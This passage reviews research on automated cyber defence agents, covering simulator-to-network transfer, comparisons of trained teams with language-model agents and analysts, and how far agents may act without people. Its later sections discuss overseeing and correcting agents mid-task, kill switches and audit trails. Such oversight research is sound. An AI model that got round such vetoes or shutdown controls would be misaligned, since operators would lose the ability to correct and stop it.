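### Changing priorities without retraining

Budgets and rewards fix an organisation's priorities before training, but priorities can change during an incident. A hospital might normally put availability first, then switch to confidentiality when an intruder approaches patient records. *Adaptive Policy Shaping*, published in October 2026, adjusts a trained policy while it runs. The paper uses a single defender in a modified version of the second CAGE contest's network.

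The modified network comes from an earlier study by Cadet and colleagues (2025), who added a database server, a front-end server and an authentication server. *Adaptive Policy Shaping* keeps these servers but leaves them out of the normal reward. Confidentiality depends on the database and authentication servers, integrity on the front-end and authentication servers, and availability on all three. A second policy, which needs no training, gives higher probabilities to actions that protect the servers relevant to the chosen priority. The defender then mixes the two:

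π(a) = (1 − α) × π_trained(a) + α × π_priority(a)

If the trained policy has a 10% chance of restoring the database and the priority policy has a 60% chance, setting α to 0.5 gives a 35% chance. An operator can change α or the priority at any time. In the adaptive version, α is 1 while the attacker is affecting a relevant server and 0 otherwise.

The researchers compared this with retraining the defender using a bonus for protecting the relevant servers. The table shows results against an attacker that targets the added servers. Damage is a weighted measure of harm to those servers, so lower is better. The larger network had its own trained policies and longer episodes.

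| Defender | Confidentiality, 16 machines: score | Damage | Availability, 46 machines: score | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | −3,199 | 0.61 | −8,343 | 0.56 |
| Trained policy, unchanged | −588 | 0.61 | −2,102 | 0.59 |
| Equal mix | −991 | 0.29 | −11,627 | 0.14 |
| Adaptive | −970 | 0.28 | −11,206 | 0.08 |
| Priority policy only | −3,648 | 0.27 | −29,726 | 0.08 |
| Retrained with the highest bonus | −723 | 0.27 | −2,974 | 0.48 |

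The unchanged policy protected the added servers no better than monitoring, because its reward did not account for them. On the small network, the adaptive version more than halved the damage but scored about 380 points lower on the original task. Retraining reduced the damage at least as much and lowered the score less, but an organisation would have to retrain whenever its priorities changed.

On the larger network, retraining for availability mostly failed, perhaps because the bonus was too rare for the agent to learn from. The adaptive version still protected the three types of server, but it neglected the rest of the network so badly that it scored lower than a defender that only monitored. This network had nine servers to protect, so the attacker was affecting at least one of them much of the time, and the priority policy probably stayed in control.

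The adaptive version clearly outperforms the equal mix when the attacker ignores the priority servers. In that case, it scored −731 for confidentiality on the small network, compared with −804 for the equal mix and −729 for the unchanged policy. However, it reacts only after the attacker has affected a server, which leaves at least one step without protection. The researchers suggest responding to earlier signs of compromise.

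No operators were asked what they wanted or shown the resulting decisions. Instead, formulas define which actions serve each priority, and the damage measure gives confidentiality three times the weight of integrity or availability. The alignment score is the share of steps on which the defender takes an action that the formula counts as serving the priority. The priority policy gets a perfect 1.00 for alignment, even for availability on the larger network, where its performance score was more than three times as bad as that of monitoring alone.

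## Does training in simulation carry over to real networks?

Almost all the scores so far come from simulators. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the setting a policy trained in and the network it would defend. Hicks and colleagues divide it into a virtualisation gap and a modelling gap. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the real network and its virtual copy, including the users and attackers. The modelling gap comes from translating the defender's job into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. An agent trained on an exact copy of a company's network would face no virtualisation gap, but it could still fail if its training observations included facts that no real sensor can report.

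### Differences between the virtual and the real network

A simple simulator takes little computing power to run, but an agent may learn its quirks. In CAGE 4, for example, a Restore always takes five steps. A real reset might take two minutes on a laptop and an hour on a database server, so an agent that had learned to restore servers just before a busy period could leave one offline when users need it most. Hicks and colleagues warn that agents that learn such quirks may do very well in the simulator but behave badly and unpredictably on a real network.

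Whether training carries over also depends on how realistic the simulated attackers and users are. If the attackers are too predictable, the defender will be brittle. If the users are unrealistic, it may learn to stop attacks in ways that disrupt normal traffic. Attacks are also much more frequent in simulators than on most real networks. Every CAGE 4 episode starts with an intruder already in the contractor network, so the benchmark never tests how a team behaves when there is no intruder.

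Hicks and colleagues recommend starting with the smallest version of the problem that keeps its main decisions, then adding detail in stages and checking the simulator against real software at each stage. They are wary of moderately detailed custom simulators, which can be complicated and still not match real behaviour.

### Errors in the translation

Hicks and colleagues use the term "magic" observations for information that a simulator can provide but a real network cannot, such as a list of compromised machines. Suppose two of a network's 100 machines are compromised. A defender that sees the true state can restore exactly those two. On the real network, it has to rely on a detector, which might flag 80% of compromised machines and 5% of clean ones. On average, that detector would flag 1.6 compromised machines and 4.9 clean ones. If the defender still restores every flagged machine, about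 three quarters of its Restores will take a clean machine offline. The Yawning Titan experiments with Transformer policies gave the defender this kind of perfect information.

The opposite error is giving the agent less information than a human analyst would have. An alert bit records only that a process looked suspicious, but an analyst could also look up the process's name, who started it and what it connected to.

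Actions can also be too simple. "Block traffic between two zones" is one action in CAGE 4, but on a real firewall somebody has to turn it into rules for particular addresses, ports and directions. Giving the agent those finer choices would make its actions more realistic but slow its learning.

Time is harder to represent. Many simulators let the attacker, users and defender take turns, whereas on a real network they all act at once. An intruder might copy a password ten seconds into a two-minute reset and use it on another machine. In a simulator with turns and instant resets, the theft can only come before or after the reset. McFadden and colleagues found that the order of turns also affects what agents learn.

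An agent trained with shorter time steps plans less far ahead unless the developer also raises the discount factor. A discount factor of 0.99 cuts the weight of a reward 100 steps away to about 37%. That reward is 50 minutes away if each step lasts 30 seconds, but only about eight minutes away if each step lasts five seconds. With five-second steps, damage an hour ahead hardly counts.

Hicks and colleagues consider the representation of time an open problem. One simulator, R3ACE, runs in continuous time, so events can happen at any moment, but its developers have demonstrated it only on a very small problem.

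### What a team adds

The guidelines are for single agents, but Hicks and colleagues think many of them also apply to teams. The gap between simulation and real networks is probably wider for teams, because their members also have to work together.

In CAGE 4, all the agents share one clock and every message arrives. On a real network, two agents might decide at the same moment to block a link, but one firewall could apply the change in a second while the other waits two minutes for approval. For those two minutes, only one end of the link is blocked, which was the worst outcome in the two-agent link example.

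An error in one agent's training can also affect the others. If alerts in one subnet differ from those in the simulator, the agent there will behave differently, and its teammates will face behaviour they didn't encounter in training. A change in alerts can greatly reduce performance, as it did for Contractor's DIAL team, whose score collapsed when the simulator missed half of the port scans.

### Simulation, emulation and live tests

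A simulator stores the network as a set of variables and updates them after each action. An emulator runs real operating systems and services on virtual machines or in containers, so an exploit works only if the software has the flaw it targets. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) gives three reasons for choosing simulation: it needs fewer resources, is simpler to implement and scales well.

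Training is much faster in a simulator than in an emulator. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained a defender for an industrial network in a simulator, and training converged in about an hour on a laptop-class processor. A full training run of five million steps would have taken nearly five years in their emulator, where each step took 30 seconds because the attack tools and network traffic ran in real time.

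| | Simulation | Emulation | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs | A simplified model of the network | Real software on a copy of the network | The network people are using |
| Speed | Millions of steps in hours | Close to real time | Real time |
| Main cost | Building a good model | Machines, set-up and waiting | Risk to users and services |
| What success would show | The agent can learn the task as modelled | Its observations and actions work with real software | It works on this network, against the attacks that occurred |
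| What would remain unknown | Whether the model is accurate | How it copes with real users and intruders | How it copes with other attacks |

Some environments combine a simulator for training with an emulator for testing. *Towards a high fidelity training environment* (2024) describes one of these, Cyberwheel. Its developers first tried to extend the simulator from the second CAGE contest, but that simulator had no emulator and its network layout was hard to change. Cyberwheel bases its observations on existing detection tools, which helps avoid magic observations.

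NASimEmu does something similar for attackers by adding an emulator to an existing attack simulator and giving both the same interface. An agent trained in simulation can then run on the emulated network without new inputs and outputs. Researchers can also check whether a simulated attack has the same effect as the real tool. A shared interface makes transfer easier to test, but the agent may still do worse in the emulator than in simulation.

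### From simulated to emulated water tanks

Le and Stadler studied such a transfer using an emulated plant with three supervisory computers, two industrial controllers and two water tanks, all running in containers. An attacker started in the office network and tried to take over a supervisory computer and use it to tamper with the tanks. A single defender, trained with PPO, could reset one supervisory computer, one tank process or the whole system. Resetting a machine changed its address and login details. The defender lost 10 points for each step with a corrupted tank, 2 for resetting a computer and 3 for resetting a tank process.

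Every 30 seconds, the defender received only six packet counts, which measured traffic between subnets and to or from particular machines. Normal plant operation also produced traffic, so a high count did not necessarily mean an attack.

To make the simulator's packet counts realistic, Le and Stadler ran attacks in the emulator for 14 days and recorded 40,000 periods of traffic. Measuring how traffic depends on both the state of the plant and the defender's action would have taken about 95 years, because there were 52,500 combinations and they estimated that each would need about 2,000 measurements. They therefore assumed that traffic depends only on what the attacker is doing at that moment. As a result, a reset has no effect on the simulator's packet counts, although a restarting machine would probably change them in a real plant.

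The best defender used a particle filter, which keeps 500 guesses about the state of the plant. At each step, the filter updates the guesses based on the expected behaviour of the plant and the attacker, then favours those that fit the new packet counts. If an intruder controls the engineering workstation in 300 of the 500 guesses, the defender estimates a 60% chance that the workstation is compromised.

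In simulation, this defender did better than a handwritten rule that reset a machine or process when the expected damage passed a threshold. It did almost as well as an idealised agent that could see the true state. Two other versions used the packet counts without the filter and did worse, and giving one of them the last four readings instead of only the latest did not help.

The defender with the filter did less well in the emulator than in simulation, as Le and Stadler had expected, but its performance remained close to the idealised agent's against all three types of attacker. This is good evidence that a policy trained in a simulator can still work on real software when the simulator uses traffic measured on the same system.

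Pogorelec (2026), however, points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the filter relies on a model of the attacker's behaviour, which a real intruder would not supply. Le and Stadler did not test other plant layouts or unfamiliar types of attack, and they have yet to add safety limits on when a process may be reset. Their emulator results also omit the handwritten rule, so it is unclear whether learning still outperformed it there.

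Each defender played only 20 emulated episodes against each attacker because 20 episodes took about 17 hours. If a defender failed disastrously in 5% of episodes, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no such failure in 20. Emulated results are more realistic than simulated ones, but there are fewer of them, so rare failures are easier to miss.

Le and Stadler plan to test the method on an industrial testbed with a partner. Pogorelec suggests a simpler use for the filter that would not need reinforcement learning: showing human operators the probability that an intruder has taken over each machine.

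### The UK's attempt to transfer an agent

The largest effort described here was the UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD), which ended in March 2025. The government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded it, and the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash led the work on defenders. The defender work alone included more than £20 million of research, according to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025). The programme developed four environments, each more realistic than the last.

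| Environment | Type | Purpose or main features |
|---|---|---|
| Yawning Titan | Abstract simulator | Quick experiments with different layouts, rewards and actions |
| PrimAITE | More detailed simulator | Activity patterns and communication needs for individual machines |
| Imaginary Yak | Emulator | Containers and virtual machines |
| PalisAIDE | Most realistic environment | Virtual machines and hardware |

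One aim was to train an agent in PrimAITE and move it to PalisAIDE. Three companies developed and trained several agents for a simulated military communications network. The defence company QinetiQ then evaluated the agents independently and tested the best one in PalisAIDE, as described in QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps*.

Hicks and colleagues cite a 2025 NATO paper by James Short, who reported some success with the transfer but also a significant engineering challenge. Part of the engineering was ARCHON, software that connects agents to either environment. According to Frazer-Nash's newsletter, running an agent in both took little extra effort once it had the right adapter.

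QinetiQ found that differences in how the two environments were configured contributed to the sim-to-real gap, and that more varied training could make agents more robust. In its account, QinetiQ gives no scores and does not state how many machines the agent defended. The programme's researchers had said in August 2024 that the largest network their trained agents had successfully defended had about 20 nodes. The reported "some success" therefore shows that transfer is possible, but not how much performance the agent lost or whether the method would work on a large network.

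QinetiQ's method for testing the agent is more informative than the published result. The evaluators measured how well users could complete their missions, rather than counting reward points. They compared normal operation with an undefended attack, and checked how far the agent could restore the network. They also ran the agent without an attack to see whether it did any harm.

That last test matters because real attacks are rare. Suppose users normally complete 98% of their tasks, but only 60% on a day with an attack. A defender raises the 60% to 90%, but its false alarms lower the figure on quiet days to 97%. If one day in 100 has an attack, task completion rises by 30 percentage points on that day and falls by one point on each of the other 99. Users would complete fewer tasks overall, though the defender would still be worth using if an attack did lasting damage, such as the theft of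 secret plans. This problem would not show up in a benchmark with an attack in every episode.

### Ships, drones and other tests

As part of ARCD, the engineering company BMT and its partner ADSP also worked with Dstl to install learned multi-agent defenders on a realistic stand-in for a Royal Navy platform management system, which controls a ship's machinery. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) later announced that software had defended a stand-in for military industrial controls by itself, which it called a world first. The announcement gives no attack results or comparison with simpler defenders.

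In another project, Exalens and Frazer-Nash installed a "cyber first aid" agent on a Dstl drone system. The newsletter describes successful integration in the first field trials, meaning the agent's responses worked with the drone's systems. It does not report how well the agent stopped attacks.

| Test | Setting | Reinforcement learning? | More than one defender? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
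| PrimAITE to PalisAIDE | Emulated military network | Yes | No | Some success, no scores |
| Ship control system | Stand-in for a Royal Navy system | Yes | Yes | Demonstration, no scores |
| First aid agent | Drone system in the field | Yes | No | Successful integration |
| Water tanks | Containers | Yes | No | Close to an agent that saw the true state |

Of these tests, only the ship demonstration used a team, and it has no published scores, so there is little evidence on how coordination between learned defenders changes outside the simulator. To measure this, researchers would need to run the same team in both settings, then repeat the test with delayed messages and with one agent switched off.

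More realistic tests were under way when ARCD ended. The company Trustworthy AI was building an emulator with Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for imitating attackers, and Elastic Defend, a product that protects individual machines. The consultancy Accenture was due to have human attackers test the agent in this emulator. BAE Systems was also working with teams from CASTLE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, to test agents against unfamiliar attackers and on unfamiliar networks. CASTLE also helped fund Le and Stadler's work.

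Rice and colleagues know of no defender trained by reinforcement learning that is used in production. The parts of ARCD that Frazer-Nash considered closest to practical use were mostly supporting tools, including simulated users and attackers for a military training range, and software that helps human defenders understand what is happening on their networks.

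## How do trained teams compare with playbooks, language models and people?

An organisation that wants to respond faster to intrusions can write more playbooks, train a policy, use a language-model agent or hire more analysts. Nobody appears to have tested all four on the same network against the same attacks, so the table combines evidence from separate studies with general features of each option.

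| | Playbook | Trained policy | Language-model agent | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Almost none | About a millisecond | Seconds, or longer if it plans ahead | Minutes or more |
| Main cost | Writing and updating rules | Building a simulator and training | Computation for every decision | Salaries and night shifts |
| Unfamiliar attack | No response unless an alert matches | Responds, but sometimes badly | Can use general knowledge, with mixed results | Can investigate beyond the alert |
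| Explanation | The rule that fired | Probabilities for each action | A written reason, which may be wrong | A reason that colleagues can question |
| Predictability | Same alert, same response | Often picks actions at random | Can change with the wording of the prompt | Varies between people |

In *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) measured 0.97 milliseconds per choice for a trained agent in CybORG.

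Rule-based defenders won the CAGE 4 contest, the closest thing to a test of playbooks. But programmers wrote these defenders' rules specifically for the contest, and a typical commercial playbook does less. We therefore don't know how a trained team compares with the playbooks a company already uses.

### Language models on CAGE 4

In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used language models to control CAGE 4 agents. Their software translated each observation into text, and the model replied with an action and a reason. The prompt gave the model the role of a cybersecurity expert and explained the actions, but did not mention a simulation or a score.

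One study compared a team run entirely by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a team of KEEP agents that the researchers had trained themselves. Averaged over several scripted attackers, the KEEP team scored −493 and the GPT-4o-mini team scored −2,547. Against an attacker that concentrated on stopping services, the GPT-4o-mini team did worse than no defence.

The KEEP team was also about 104 times faster, with an average running time of 45 seconds compared with 4,705 for the language model. But the language model needed only one or two seconds per decision, a delay that would rarely matter on a real network, where resetting a machine takes minutes. The cost might matter more, since five agents make 2,500 decisions in an episode and each one requires a call to the model.

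The experiment probably understates what even these models could do. The prompt warned that Restore and blocking traffic could disrupt users, and the model that Castro and colleagues examined most closely avoided Restore. The researchers also left out the Sleep action, so agents kept giving orders while busy. In an earlier test of three prompt styles, the style they later used scored worst for GPT-4o-mini, at −3,810 compared with −2,888 for plain instructions. Each experiment lasted only two episodes, but the gap of about 2,000 points between the teams is too large for that alone to explain.

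In a mixed team, one language model guarded headquarters and four KEEP agents guarded the other zones. The agents used their eight message bits as follows:

- five bits showed which agents' areas malicious activity was coming from;
- two gave the worst level of compromise in the sender's own area;
- one showed whether the sender was busy.

Castro and colleagues tested four language models at headquarters. OpenAI's o3-mini scored best but was the slowest. DeepSeek-V3 scored worst, and o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini were in between. The o3-mini agent removed processes or blocked traffic when teammates reported a compromise, so it could use messages from trained agents without being trained for the task itself.

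The model's written reasons also exposed mistakes. In several cases it attributed a message to the wrong teammate, and in others it changed the meaning of an action. A KEEP agent that misread a message would leave no written record of the error. But a plausible reason doesn't prove that the model acted on it, so operators would still have to check the explanations against what the agent did.

### Tests from 2026

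All those models are now old. More recent tests are more favourable to language models, but none repeats the CAGE 4 comparison with a current model.

Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, simulated networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts in Cyberwheel. The defender has two levels. Every five steps, a planner picks a subnet, and at each step an executor deploys a decoy there, isolates a host or does nothing. The researchers trained both levels with PPO separately for each network size, then replaced one or both with language models not trained for the task. The table gives the share of steps on which the attacker disrupted a server.

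| Planner and executor | 15 hosts | 100 hosts | 1,010 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and PPO | 1.22% | 5.10% | 15.20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B and PPO | 16.45% | 3.20% | 9.25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B for both | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B for both | 4.45% | 5.75% | 14.10% |
| Trendyol-70B, a security model, for both | 0.05% | 2.80% | 11.60% |

Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, almost completely stopped the attacker on all three networks without retraining. The much smaller Llama model did not, and specialising a model in security did not guarantee good results on larger networks.

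Combining language models with trained controllers worked less well. On the smallest network, using Llama-3.3-70B to direct a trained executor made the result far worse, perhaps because the executor had learned to work with a different planner. On the largest network, three different language-model planners produced identical results to the last digit. Either they chose the same subnets or the executor behaved the same way regardless.

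The main measures count the attacker's successes but not disruption to users, so a defender that isolated many clean hosts could score very well. The experiment also had no handwritten defender, and all the results come from one random seed, with 20 episodes per condition. The comparison shows that a language model can beat this particular trained defender, which may be much weaker than KEEP.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) used real software on virtual machines instead of simulators. Both attacker and defender were language-model agents. On two networks with 6 and 30 hosts, the attacker captured every target with no defender present and none against the best defensive set-up. On a harder company network, defenders using Claude Opus 4.6 cut the number of compromised hosts by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its previous speed.

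A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster on that company network. But it failed to change stolen credentials and locked itself out of the system, and the attacker took 11 of 13 hosts, as many as with no defender. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics or for the company that supplied the test networks. The results are still useful evidence that fast detection doesn't guarantee a good response. The published comparison is with an undefended network, so we can't tell from it whether a trained policy or an analyst would have done better.

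Two other systems make language models plan before they act. The system in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) tests possible recovery actions on a virtual copy of the network. Its recovery success rate was 18 to 31 percentage points higher than those of leading general-purpose models. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes a small model that itself simulates the consequences of a response. It recovered 23% faster than the systems it was compared with. However, the simulation can be slow on complex networks, so planning reduces the speed advantage over people.

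A language model can also help during training. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), one advises a PPO defender based on the defender's recent failures. In principle, this could combine a language model's general knowledge with the speed of a trained policy.

### Tests with people

Direct comparisons with people are rare and don't use professional analysts. For *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), Aref, Wei and Mandayam recruited 80 software and IT workers online, and each played a 40-round game against a learning attacker. In each round, the attacker chose one of six nodes to attack and the defender chose one to protect. Trained defenders played the same game in simulation.

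People did slightly better in the last ten rounds, when the attacker mostly used what it had learned, but the trained defenders did better in rounds 11 to 20. The differences were small, and the defender could lose at most one node per round, so even poor play earned a fairly high score. Aref and colleagues made no statistical claim comparing people with the trained defenders. Showing half the participants the attacker's likely next moves did not reliably improve their results.

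One randomised trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), did recruit professionals. Its 167 security analysts each sorted a queue of 25 emails. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email, a short reason and a statement of how accurate the agent was. The agent made no mistakes on the chosen emails, so the researchers introduced errors to test whether analysts would notice them. This design could also test a network defender, but sorting emails is much easier to undo than restoring a server.

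No published experiment seems to have given professional analysts and a trained team the same network to defend.

### From advice to acting alone

An organisation can use both software and people, and decide for each action how much an agent may do without a person.

| Degree of autonomy | What happens after an alert |
|---|---|
| Advising | The agent recommends a Restore, and an analyst decides what to do and does it |
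| Acting after approval | The agent prepares the Restore and waits for an analyst to confirm it |
| Acting with a veto | The agent starts the Restore, or announces it, and an analyst can stop it |
| Acting alone | The agent restores the machine without anyone reviewing the decision |

The NCSC calls the second arrangement "human in the loop", the third "human on the loop" and the fourth "human out of the loop", as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

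The best argument for more autonomy is that an agent loses its speed advantage if it needs approval at every step, as Lohn and colleagues point out. Approval also takes up analysts' time. If a CAGE 4 step lasted 30 seconds, KEEP would request a Restore about every three minutes and H-MARL Expert about every seven. Analysts who receive so many requests may start to approve them without checking.

The argument for human approval is that agents make many serious mistakes and cannot be held accountable for them. More than half of KEEP's Restores were on clean machines. Attackers could exploit this by deliberately triggering false alerts. Lohn and colleagues note that speed is not always decisive, because large file transfers take time and some attackers move slowly to avoid detection.

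Whether an analyst's approval is worth the delay depends on the action. Suppose an agent orders 100 resets, of which 46 are correct, about the same share as KEEP's. The agent loses 2 points for each step an intruder spends on a machine and 1 point for each needless reset. An analyst who always judges correctly would prevent 54 needless resets and save 54 points. But the agent would lose 92 points for each step of waiting, so approval would do more harm than good even if it took a single step. If the penalty for a needless reset were instead 20 points, because the machine runs a hospital's booking system, the analyst would save 1,080 points, and approval would be worth a delay of up to 11 steps.

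Analysts also make mistakes, and adding a person does not always improve a decision. Aref and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, mainly on decision-making tasks.

An organisation could start by requiring human approval for an agent's actions and relax this as evidence builds up. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a simulated operations centre that did this with an assistant called CyberAlly. At first, people reviewed every alert it flagged. Later they only supervised its routine classifications, and eventually they let it isolate machines by itself under set rules. But a good record at classifying phishing emails is weak evidence that an agent will isolate servers at the right time, so each type of action needs its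 own test.

### Correcting a team while it works

A veto or correction helps only if it reaches the agent in time and the agent can carry it out. Rice and colleagues tested this with a scripted overseer for KEEP and H-MARL Expert. The overseer could see exactly which machines the attacker held and ordered the agent responsible for one of them to restore it. It then waited at least 32 steps before giving that agent another order.

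Rice and colleagues compared two ways of delivering these corrections. In the first, the overseer sent each order immediately, and the simulator dropped it if the agent was busy. In the second, the overseer waited until the agent was free. The scores are averages over 100 episodes.

| Supervision | KEEP, standard attacker | H-MARL Expert, standard attacker | KEEP, harsher attacker | H-MARL Expert, harsher attacker |
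|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −187 | −136 | −1,116 | −843 |
| Orders sent at once | −200 | −161 | −663 | −744 |
| Orders held until the agent was free | −175 | −133 | −491 | −428 |

Against the standard attacker, holding the orders raised KEEP's score by 25.3 points per episode and H-MARL Expert's by 27.6. Of those gains, 11.9 and 20.6 points respectively came from avoiding penalties for extra Restores, including those that never ran.

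The gain over no supervision was much smaller, at 12.5 and 3.3 points. H-MARL Expert's gain could easily be due to chance, and the evidence for KEEP's is borderline. Both teams scored worse with orders sent at once than with no supervision. Supervision helped much more against the harsher attacker, where holding the orders added 173 points for KEEP and 316 for H-MARL Expert.

The way orders are delivered can also distort a comparison between teams. When the overseer sent orders immediately, it recovered 49% of the extra damage the harsher attacker did to KEEP but only 14% for H-MARL Expert. The gap was this large because H-MARL Expert's agents were busy more often, which could be mistaken for the team being much harder to supervise. When orders were held, the figures were 67% for KEEP and 59% for H-MARL Expert.

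These results measure the delivery of corrections. They do not measure human judgement, because the overseer had a perfect list of compromised machines, which a real analyst would not have. An analyst might therefore add less, but could also use actions other than Restore. A control screen should show when an agent is busy and keep the analyst's order until the agent can act on it. Rice and colleagues tried a version that kept the first order. Against the harsher attacker, it did about as well for KEEP as waiting to decide, but lowered H-MARL Expert's score by about 30 points.

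### What institutions ask for

In June 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and the Alan Turing Institute published the report by Lohn and colleagues, based partly on interviews with 23 experts. It found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use and set out six requirements:

- **Adaptability:** it keeps up with changing threats.
- **Auditability:** it records its decisions and the reasons for them.
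- **Directability:** operators can redirect it or shut it down.
- **Observability:** operators can see what is happening and how well it is performing.
- **Security:** attackers cannot steal or take over the agents.
- **Transferability:** it works on networks that differ from its training environment.

Lohn and colleagues also proposed a scale of autonomy like the one for self-driving cars, with levels that depend on how complex an action is and how much damage a mistake could do.

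Three years later, UK officials are asking for similar controls. In the September 2026 article on why defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers, Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Martin reports that Chismon suggests judging the risk of automating a task by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and starting with low-risk work such as summarising threat reports. By these tests, closing one forbidden connection is usually safer to automate than a Restore. An administrator can reopen a connection, but resetting a machine can permanently destroy evidence of the attack and any files that nobody had backed up.

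According to Turner, the NCSC also advises in its interim guidance that named people should be responsible for higher-risk agents and that logs should be impossible to alter where feasible. Organisations should always be able to "pull the plug", which may require cutting an agent's network access as well as stopping the program. They may also want to run agents only during office hours at first.

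The same agency has more ambitious long-term plans. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that its proposed national defence system, Cyber Shield, would use red and blue agents that could find and counter weaknesses without necessarily needing human intervention. Each organisation would keep control of its own agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. These plans are compatible with Chismon's caution, which concerns what is ready now.

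In August 2026, the US Army set out more specific requirements for Project Griffin, a pilot programme for agents that respond to attacks. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) lists an automatic audit trail, an undo function and a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds. Administrators must also be able to set how confident an agent must be before taking a given level of action. The programme covers seven types of command so far, from temporary firewall blocks to patching. Every action would create or update a service ticket, according to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*.

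A confidence threshold is hard to apply to a trained policy because the policy's action probabilities don't measure how likely it is that a machine is compromised. If KEEP gives Restore a probability of 70%, that only means it would choose Restore 70% of the time in that situation. A particle filter like the one in Le and Stadler's water tank study does estimate the chance that a machine is compromised.

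The Army is also worried about the running costs of language models and about attackers taking over the agents. It has not decided how much freedom the agents will have. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future even autonomously", according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. He added that acting autonomously raises policy and legal questions.
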